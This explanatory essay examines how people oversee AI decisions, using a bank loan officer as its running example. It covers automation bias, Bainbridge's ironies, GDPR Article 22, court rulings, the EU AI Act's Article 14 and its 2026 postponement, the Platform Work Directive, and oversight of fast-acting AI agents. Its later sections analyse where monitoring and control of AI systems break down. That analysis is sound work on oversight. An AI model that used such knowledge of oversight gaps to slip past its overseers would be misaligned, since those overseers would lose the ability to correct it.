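# Human oversight of AI decisions: the authority to overrule and the knowledge to challenge

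## What it means to overrule an AI decision

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to check an AI system's outputs and intervene when they are wrong. It matters most when the outputs concern people, such as decisions about who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a course of treatment. Many laws allow AI systems to take part in such decisions only if a human can overrule them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation has to appoint and train people to do, and assesses its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

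A loan officer at a bank might open an application from a man who wants 12,000 euros for a used van and see "refuse" on the screen. She is allowed to change that decision, but she has to judge whether she should.

The word "refuse" on the officer's screen comes from a credit scoring model, which estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind or default. The FDIC (2024), a US bank supervisor, explains that lenders may use these models to approve and price loans. The bank sets a cut-off, and the system refuses every applicant whose score is on the wrong side of it. A refusal can be wrong in more than one way. The income field may hold a month of sick pay instead of the man's normal wage. The model may have learned mostly from salaried borrowers and assess a self-employed courier badly. Or the officer may think the cut-off is too strict, in which case she disagrees with the bank's policy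 and the system has made no error. If the man went on to repay a loan, that would not prove the score wrong, because four in five people with a one-in-five risk of default repay.

To overrule an AI's output is to disregard, change or reverse it so that a different decision takes effect. An officer who doubts the AI's refusal but clicks "confirm" has not overruled it. Gaube and colleagues count flagging and escalating a case as interventions, so if she passes the file to her manager she has intervened, but the refusal stands until somebody changes it.

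### Authority and competence

The officer needs both authority and competence. Authority is her power to overrule; the bank's rules must grant it, and she must be able to use it without penalty. Competence is the knowledge and skill to judge whether a particular output is right, so she needs to understand both lending and the scoring system's weak spots. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires both authority and competence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models the Act's oversight duty, summarises it as a requirement that the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the bank) assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

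Suppose she has the competence but lacks the authority. She opens the payslips, sees that the system mistook the man's sick pay for his regular wage, and knows that the refusal is wrong. But the software doesn't let her change it, or requires a form signed by two managers. Or the software lets her change it easily, but she doesn't because the bank counts exceptions when it appraises her, so the authority the rules give her is of no practical use.

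*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, lists the belief that operators have real authority among the common wrong assumptions about oversight. Operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. In lending, an officer has more to fear from overruling a refusal than from accepting one. If she approves a loan against the system's output and the borrower defaults, the loan is on record as her decision, but if she accepts a wrong refusal, nobody at the bank finds out that the applicant would have repaid.

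A loan officer can have the authority to overrule the AI but lack the competence to do it well. Even if her manager backs her and the software lets her reverse a refusal, she may be new to lending, or she may have ten years' experience but see only the refusal and a score on her screen. If she can't tell a good refusal from a bad one, she can still overrule it, but she would be guessing. Gaube and colleagues divide the task of monitoring into whether the right information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. For the loan, this means she has to be able to see the payslips, notice that one is far lower than the others, and recognise it as sick pay. Training can help her notice and interpret the information, but it can't make up for software that hides the payslips.

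The log shows that an officer reviewed the file and that the refusal went out, whether the officer lacked the authority to overrule the AI or the knowledge to challenge it. This is formal oversight, which exists in the rules or the workflow whether or not it changes any decision. Effective oversight reduces the number or severity of harmful decisions, and it requires both authority and competence, and probably other things too. Gaube and colleagues add willingness to act and the time and effort that intervening takes. The EDPS, following four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024, adds that the overseer's intentions must fit the role.

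### Approving, watching and reviewing

The bank can involve the officer at different points. Under prior approval, no letter goes out until she clicks to approve it. Under monitoring, the system sends refusals automatically at, say, six in the evening, and she can stop any of them before then. Under review after a complaint, she sees only the files of people who have objected to a decision they have already received.

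In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) separate approval from monitoring with a causal test, which asks whether there would be a decision if the human did nothing. An approver is a "gate", and the process stops without her. A monitor is a "switch", able to redirect a process that runs without her. An influential scale of automation levels treats the two as a small difference in degree, with approval at level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) and monitoring at level 6 (the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time). Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind, and the loan office example supports their view. If an approver leaves her desk, files pile up and somebody notices, but if a monitor leaves hers, refusals still go out and the office looks as efficient as before.

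Approval has a weakness too. The officer must deal with every file, and the quickest way to do that is to click "approve" each time. Baum and Laux don't consider a person who approves everything without real judgement an overseer. They reserve "human oversight" for the corrective role, and only where the person is prepared for it and able to step in. They complain that the term is commonly used more loosely. The EDPS, for example, includes doctors and police officers who take the final decision themselves in its discussion of human oversight. One person may also both approve and correct. The officer who approves single files may be the only one in a position to notice that the system keeps refusing couriers, though Baum and Laux warn that someone who is part of a process has less distance from it.

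Review after a complaint differs from the after-the-fact review that Baum and Laux describe, such as a weekly audit, which is meant to correct how the system behaves in future. A complaint reopens one decision that has already taken effect, and by then a refused applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. Reviewers who rely on complaints also see fewer kinds of error. Hardly anyone complains about getting a loan that the bank should have refused, and applicants who mistake a wrong refusal for a right one don't complain either. But the reviewer does have the applicant's own account of their finances, which the approver lacked.

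His right to contest the decision brings that account to the bank's attention. It is easy to confuse this right with the officer's power to overrule. She acts for the bank, can act without anyone asking, and changes the outcome herself. He is the person affected by the decision, and he can only make the bank look again. His right is worth little to him if the reviewer is not allowed to depart from the score or cannot see what is wrong with it. Her power is no substitute for his right, because he knows that the low payslip was sick pay and she may not know this. He also has to know that there is something to contest. The EDPS points out that people are not always aware that an automated system took part in a decision about them, and it holds that deployers owe them an explanation clear enough to let them challenge the result.

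### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, whether or not the output is right. If the officer reads the payslips and bank statements and then agrees with "refuse", she shows no automation bias, even if she is wrong. She may have lacked competence, or the decisive document may have been missing from the file. If she agrees because the word is on the screen and never opens the payslips, she shows automation bias, even when the refusal is correct.

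Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The officer makes an error of omission when she passes a forged payslip that the system failed to flag. The EDPS, while disclaiming any legal interpretation, concludes that a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because it came from an automated system.

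Overseers can also err by rejecting good advice, a habit researchers often call algorithm aversion. A loan officer who distrusts the system might approve an applicant it rightly rejected, leaving him with a debt he cannot repay. Her decisions to overrule the system can also be unfair, for instance if she makes them mainly for applicants who remind her of her brother.

A bank learns little from counting how often an overseer overrules its AI, because the count combines justified overrides with mistaken ones. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer must pick out real signals among things that resemble them. She can fail by missing signals or by seeing ones that are not there. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she overrules, and the false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that she overrules. The plain override rate is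 the share of all outputs that she overrules.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong. An officer who overrules exactly those 50 and a colleague who overrules 50 correct decisions both have an override rate of 5 per cent. The officer has a hit rate of 100 per cent and a false-override rate of zero, while the colleague has a hit rate of zero and a false-override rate of about 5 per cent.

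### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument that checking a machine is harder than it looks. Her examples come mostly from industrial process plants, with some from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of the expected result. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which applies her approach to its own field, interprets the term as a solution that enlarges the problem.

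She starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the automated ones and take over when they fail. According to the vigilance studies she cites, even highly motivated people can monitor a display effectively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down figures without taking them in.

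Operators take over badly because skill fades without use. People recall knowledge well when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only through practice with feedback, so classroom teaching alone is not enough. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, yet he has to step in when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators switched the process back to manual.

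The irony Bainbridge calls "more serious" is that the company installs the machine because it does the work better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If designers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster and with more variables than a person can follow, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task", since there is little reason for the operator's judgement to prevail if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

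Her remedies include a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. She ends her discussion of training by saying that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge's account of plant operators applies only partly to loan officers. A loan officer has no manual skill to lose, and she has an afternoon to decide, while a plant operator may have seconds. But loan officers also lose practice when a system makes the decisions. Someone who granted loans herself for ten years before the system arrived knows what a risky file looks like, while a colleague who joined later has only seen files that already include the system's answer. Loan officers also get only part of the feedback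 that Bainbridge considers essential, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to show whether he would have repaid.

The "impossible task" is more feasible than it sounds, because a human overseer can get information that the model lacks. A loan officer, for example, can phone an applicant's employer and learn that the income figure in the file is wrong. She can then be right about that application even if the model is better at predicting default across 1,000 files. The value of oversight depends on how often overseers have such information and whether they can tell when they do.

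### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts set out what the bank must arrange, and court rulings show what a judge will accept as a human decision, but neither shows whether the officer opens the payslips. Theory can show when her overruling improves decisions on average, given stated assumptions about how accurate she and the system are. Its conclusions are only as good as those assumptions, which have to be checked against actual people.

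In experiments, researchers can measure the hit rate and the false-override rate directly, because they plant the errors and know which outputs are wrong. In one experiment the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. But the conditions are artificial, since participants usually know they are in a study, errors may be far more frequent than at work, and nobody risks a worse appraisal by disagreeing with the AI. Most experiments in effect give every participant full authority, so researchers learn a good deal from them about competence but much less about authority.

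Operating records cover real decisions with real consequences. They often include the override rate but seldom the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that officers overrode. Calculating the hit rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and a refused loan has no repayment history to show whether the refusal was right. A very low override rate could mean that the system is excellent or that officers have given up challenging it.

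Inquiries and interviews are needed to learn the reasons and pressures behind people's decisions. Investigators of Robodebt, the automated scheme through which Australia's government pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, could examine internal policies and performance targets, which a log of decisions would not contain. But governments tend to open inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries are a better guide to how oversight fails than to how often it fails. Witnesses also have an interest in defending their own conduct.

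Untested proposals for organising oversight are the weakest evidence, because they show only what their authors expect to work. Once an office tries a proposal, researchers can count the office's wrong decisions and, preferably, compare them with those of a similar office that changed nothing.

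## What laws and courts require of the overseer

Dozens of laws and official guidelines require a human to take part in decisions that an algorithm informs, but they differ on what that human must be able to do. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were guidance from public bodies. The other ten concerned risk scores in the United States, which courts apply to defendants and a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

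Green sorted the documents by the principle each emphasised. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion, and seven require the human's input to be "meaningful". A law against solely automated decisions, read literally, requires only that some person be involved. Keeping discretion means that the person must also have the authority to depart from the score. Only the "meaningful" group also addresses what the person knows. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green inferred roughly what it requires. The overseer must have the authority and competence to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the output.

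The supreme courts of Indiana (*Malenchik*, 2010) and Wisconsin (*Loomis*, 2016) accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court also ordered that reports showing judges a COMPAS score include written warnings about its limits. These warnings only modestly improve a judge's ability to challenge a score. A judge who knows that scores may be wrong for some groups still has to work out whether the score is wrong for a particular defendant, and Green doubts that people can do this reliably.

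### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known law that applies only to solely automated decisions is the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

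Article 22 of the GDPR sets no requirements for the human who intervenes, so regulators issued guidance. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It said the overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took the same position and warned that a decision a human merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22.

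Under this guidance, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a loan officer confirm the system's decisions. The officer must be able to change a refusal and must look at the applicant's payslips as well as the score. But the regulators do not define "competence". They do not specify how much training or experience the officer needs, or what share of wrong refusals she should catch.

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve decisions, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can correct the system. A bank could comply with one article and breach the other. An officer who monitors outgoing refusals may be a good overseer under the AI Act, but on the common reading of Article 22, the refusals she did not intervene in are solely automated. If the bank instead makes her approve every file, a human takes part in each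 decision, but perhaps nobody is in a position to correct the system.

### Rulings on whether a human decided

Courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighed her data because it considered this a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's step counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain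 it because it had not calculated it.

The ruling matters to a loan officer whose bank buys its scores from outside, because her name on the refusal does not settle who made the decision. But the test is rather blunt, because it depends on how heavily lenders rely on the score. An officer who reads every file and nearly always finds the score right could look much like a colleague who reads none of them.

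In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed these cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that the employees' part amounted to little more than a symbolic act. They treated the closures as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached them. They also ordered Ola to disclose more about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. In October 2023 a district court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not properly complied and owed 584,000 euros in penalties.

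In the Uber case, the company had to satisfy the judges that its review team's work could change the result, because having a team was not enough. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to testing whether reviewers have authority in practice. But the judges ruled on only a handful of closed accounts and did not try to establish how often Uber's reviewers let a wrong closure stand.

The third case concerns what the affected person must be told. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every computing step would be enough, because a layperson could not understand them. The Court suggested that a firm might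 tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

An explanation of this kind could also help the overseer, although the ruling gives the right to the customer. Suppose a bank tells the van buyer that it would have approved him if his monthly income had been 400 euros higher. He then knows that the sick pay caused the refusal, and the officer who reads his objection will know it too.

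### Three newer tests outside the EU

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament adopted the regulators' word "meaningful" but not their explanation of it, and the Act does not require the human to have authority or competence. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

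Parliament also reduced the consequences of failing the test. A British company may now take most significant decisions by machine alone, provided it informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A British bank therefore now has less reason to pretend that a human made the decision, and the people who handle objections afterwards matter more than those involved in the original decision.

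The California privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology, with which businesses must comply from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if its human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The definition therefore includes both authority and knowledge. But a business that can describe its staff in these terms also avoids the rest of the rules for the decisions in question, including the duty to let people opt out, so it may be tempted to write the job description before paying for staff who fit it. Governor Gavin Newsom also signed SB 947, a statute on automated systems in employment, on 30 September 2026.

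Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies and grades systems by how much they affect people. In the 2021 wording that Green surveyed, decisions with a high or very high impact require specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. Staff who work with systems at the two highest levels must complete training courses. At the highest level, they must also repeat the courses, and the agency must be able to verify that they did. Few of the other texts treat knowledge as needing renewal. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills suggests that it does, though she would have wanted practice on real decisions as well as courses.

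### The AI Act: knowledge first, then power

The EU's AI Act divides the duties of human oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its capabilities and limits, including how well it performs for particular groups. The loan officer ought to learn about the model's weak spots from these instructions. If the provider tested the model mostly on salaried borrowers and found it less accurate for the self-employed, she might find that out there.

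A provider may not have all the technical information about its own system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for systems that screen job applicants. They chose a hard case, in which the provider builds its product on a language model bought from another company. The provider is legally responsible for the finished system but depends on the model's maker for technical information, and may be unable to get what it needs. The recruiter then has to oversee a ranking that her own supplier cannot fully explain.

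Article 14 is about the overseer herself. The European Commission publishes the consolidated text online as European Commission's *Article 14*, and the core of it is a list in paragraph 4. The provider must deliver a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it properly, so as to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The loan officer should know that the model handles irregular incomes badly, and be able to see when refusals of couriers start to climb.
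- Remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. If the score is a 20 per cent risk of default, she should not take it for a prediction that this man will default.
- Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

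The first three abilities are forms of knowledge and the last two are forms of power. No other text considered here describes the knowledge in such detail. But paragraph 4 places the duty on the provider, which can only make these abilities possible. It can display a warning about automation bias, for example, but it cannot make the officer remember it with 60 files left.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only rule in Article 14 that sets a number of overseers. A wide exception covers policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, and those are the fields in which a wrong match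 can do most harm. Separate verification is also hard to achieve, because two officers at neighbouring desks who see the same match on the same screen may well make the same mistake, and the second may check less carefully knowing that the first has already looked.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry out complex measures. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it if serious risks appear. They think this is too little for the organisation closest to the system's effects.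 A bank could argue that the "instructions for use" include the oversight measures, so following the instructions means implementing them. No court has had to choose between these readings because the duties do not yet apply.

Adding a human does not help a provider avoid the high-risk class, according to draft guidelines on which the Commission consulted until June 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the guidelines, a system stays high-risk if the person placed between it and the decision cannot in fact overturn the output.

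### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the listed fields, such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them. The stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

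Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank's scoring model is running in November 2027 and nobody redesigns it, Article 14 may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

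The Omnibus leaves the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged but weakens a more general duty about knowledge. Article 4 used to require every provider and deployer of AI, high-risk or not, to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The EU says the old duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies. In lending, Article 4 is the Act's only provision on overseers' knowledge that applies before December 2027, so for now a bank probably complies by offering its officers an online course, whether or not they learn from it. From then on, the stricter duty in Article 26(2) to assign competent and trained people will apply to the high-risk systems that the Act covers.

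The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products where the product laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these limits. Article 26 is not among the provisions it may limit, so even if the Commission cuts back Article 14's design duty for some type of machine, the duty to assign competent overseers remains.

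### The Platform Work Directive

Unlike the laws above, the EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) on platform work protects the overseer from her own employer. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and its Article 10 deals with the staff who oversee the software that manages them. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, these staff must have the competence, training and authority the function requires, including the right to override automated decisions. Platforms must also employ enough of them, so a platform would struggle to justify having a single overseer for all of a city's drivers.

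Article 10 also requires that these staff be protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. This addresses the problem of the officer who is allowed to overrule the system but doesn't, because the bank counts exceptions when it appraises her. A delivery company that disciplined an overseer for reinstating too many couriers would break the national law implementing the directive. A violation could be hard to prove, since a manager who passes an overseer over for promotion will seldom write down that her overruling was the reason. Even so, the directive goes beyond giving overseers formal authority by protecting them when they use it. The AI Act contains no equivalent protection for overseers.

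According to National Law Review, Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. That rule would cover the account closures that Uber drivers challenged in Amsterdam, though a company could still give a person the task of agreeing with the software.

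A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law before workers can rely on it against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and most governments missed it, so overseers in most of the EU cannot yet use their strongest legal protection. When Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) appeared at the end of November, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), citing the news site EUobserver, reports that Lithuania had also passed its law by the deadline. Several other countries had finished their consultations or published drafts. The Commission can now take the late governments to court. According to Human Rights Watch, Germany had to pay 34 million euros in 2025 for being late with a different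 directive.

The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Text | Authority the overseer must have | Knowledge she must have | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' 2018 guidance | To change the decision | "Competence", undefined; must consider all relevant data | Applies now; courts need not follow the guidance |
| UK GDPR after the 2025 Act | Not specified; involvement must be "meaningful" | Not specified | Ministers may define the term |
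| California privacy agency's rules | To make or change the decision | How to interpret and use the output; must analyse other relevant information | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
| Canada's Directive (2021 wording) | To make the final decision, at the two highest impact levels | Courses at those levels, repeated at the highest | Binds federal agencies |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26(2) | To disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system | The system's capacities and limits, automation bias, how to read the output; competence and training | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
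| Platform Work Directive Article 10 | To override automated decisions, with protection from dismissal and discipline | Competence and training, undefined | Four countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 |

### Article 14 and AI agents

All these texts suit a system that produces one output at a time, such as a score, and leaves it on a screen until someone acts on it. An AI agent instead pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as e-mail or a database, with little human involvement. A lending agent might request documents from an applicant, judge them, refuse the loan, write to the applicant and update his record within a minute.

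Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) presupposes control that people will struggle to have over AI agents. To monitor an agent and interpret its output, an overseer must be able to follow its actions as they happen, but agents can act faster than a human can read, and several may be working together. To override or halt an agent, she needs a point at which stopping helps. An automatic emergency stop needs a trigger set in advance, but agents are useful partly because they can handle situations that nobody foresaw. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. An overseer can restore the lending agent's record, but the applicant has read the refusal and may already have signed with a more expensive lender.

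Gardhouse and colleagues add a problem of information, similar to the one in recruitment. The company that sells the agent must help users to interpret it, but the Act does not oblige the maker of the underlying model to disclose enough for that. Organisations buy agents to work unattended, so every check takes away some of the benefit. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that many agents will fall outside the high-risk class, so Article 14 will not apply to them.

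No one can read every step an agent takes, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concentrates on the steps that matter most. It proposes that an agent ask for confirmation before any high-impact action, that deployers be able to adjust how much it may do alone, and that users be able to undo actions where technically possible. Confirmation creates queues, and an organisation with long queues will be tempted to require fewer confirmations. The paper therefore suggests software that works out which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others go ahead. For example, a lending agent could go on collecting documents for other applicants while one refusal waited for a loan officer's approval.

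Requiring confirmation would restore the conditions that Article 14 assumes, at least for the actions someone has marked as important. It helps less when harm builds up from many small steps, none of which seems worth confirming. An officer who has to confirm 200 actions a day may also soon stop reading them.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) instead moves oversight earlier. People set limits on what the agent may do before it starts, inspect how it behaves, and revise the limits. The paper argues that this arrangement can meet Article 14. People who can inspect the agent can understand its capacities and limitations, as 14(4)(a) requires, and if they can put its conduct into an intelligible form, they can interpret its output, as 14(4)(c) requires. The paper concedes that someone must still be responsible for this work, and Article 14 places its obligations on providers,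 while the limits that matter may depend on the deployer's business.

The reply is more convincing about the overseer's knowledge than about the power to overrule. Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". A bank can forbid its agent to refuse self-employed applicants without referring the case, which would prevent many wrong refusals. But that rule doesn't help a salaried man whom the agent has already refused because of one low payslip. Baum and Laux likewise argue that limits set in advance act on the process as a whole, and that only a person who can intervene before a decision takes effect can change that decision. They still expect advance limits to remain workable where agents act too fast for anyone to intervene, much as an engineer can adjust when a car brakes in an emergency although no driver could correct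 the braking as it happens.

Lawful oversight of agents may still be possible despite this objection, but a deployer who wants to satisfy all of Article 14(4) will need both advance limits on the many small actions and a pause before the few that could seriously harm someone. Whoever chooses which actions require a pause holds much of the overseer's power, and the law sets few requirements for what that person must know.

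### What an inspector can check

An inspector who visits the bank after December 2027 will have to decide whether its oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that nobody has settled when oversight counts as effective, when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias, or how well she must understand the system's limits. Technical standards should help, but *Regulating AI Agents* reports that they were still unfinished and due for publication at the end of 2026.

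An inspector can check procedure. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, points out that an outsider can see that a bank assigned an overseer and that she attended training, but not whether she can overrule the AI well. The paper treats these visible steps as a poor proxy for that ability.

Logs look like a better source, and Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of that duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. The bank's log might show only that the officer opened the file at 14:02 and confirmed the refusal at 14:03. To judge whether she could have caught the error, an inspector would need to know which documents were on her screen, whether the low payslip was among them, and how the system had used it. The paper treats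 even a full record as only one input to a finding that the oversight was effective.

Weak proof of this sort can also be used against the overseer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the human overseer in Article 14 may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. The better the bank documents her training and her right to overrule, the easier it becomes to say that the wrong refusal was her fault. If the software never showed her the payslip, that blame is misplaced even though the documents are accurate.

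None of the six legal texts in the table sets a minimum hit rate or a maximum false-override rate. A bank might therefore meet each requirement on paper by giving its officer a certificate, a working "reverse" button and full protection from reprisals, even if her hit rate were zero.

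## Theory: when overruling makes decisions better

A hit rate of zero is too low, but lawmakers have not settled how good an overseer must be for her overruling to do more good than harm. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to work out what she needs to catch errors at all. We can use arithmetic to calculate how many errors she must catch and how many correct decisions she can wrongly overrule.

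### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They reason that people can reliably prevent a harm only if they could do something about it, know that they could, are able to follow through, and want to.

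Causal power is the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". For the loan officer, the relevant aspect is the letter sent to the van buyer. Suppose she changes "refuse" to "approve", but the program that later sends the letters uses the system's original output. She knows the refusal is wrong, is alert and wants to correct it, but the van buyer still gets a refusal letter. Sterz and colleagues call a button like hers a pseudo-option.

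Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation to do the job, even if some gaps remain. The officer has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. If her screen shows only a score and the word "refuse", she lacks epistemic access, however experienced and well-meaning she is.

The officer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. She lacks it if, late in the afternoon, she notices the low payslip and recognises it as sick pay, but clicks "confirm" before she can stop herself because she has clicked it for the last 80 files. On this account, people can act fast and still have self-control. Someone who hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a colleague has it, because she does what she means to do.

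Fitting intentions are those that suit the overseer's role, which requires wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. An officer lacks them if she sees the error and could reverse it but leaves it because she would rather go home. So does an overseer with ill intent, such as a racist who reverses a university admissions system's high rankings of applicants of colour.

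Drawing on philosophical accounts of responsibility, Sterz and colleagues also argue that someone is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if she had the power to affect it (causal power), knew enough about her situation (epistemic access) and was in control of what she did (self-control). An effective overseer is then a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. So the officer is not responsible for the refusal if the software hid the payslips or ignored her click, but she is responsible if she saw the error and went home without correcting it. Several people can be responsible at once, so a manager who knew about the faulty software and could have had it repaired may be responsible too. They warn against using this as a legal test, because legal definitions of responsibility vary between areas of law.

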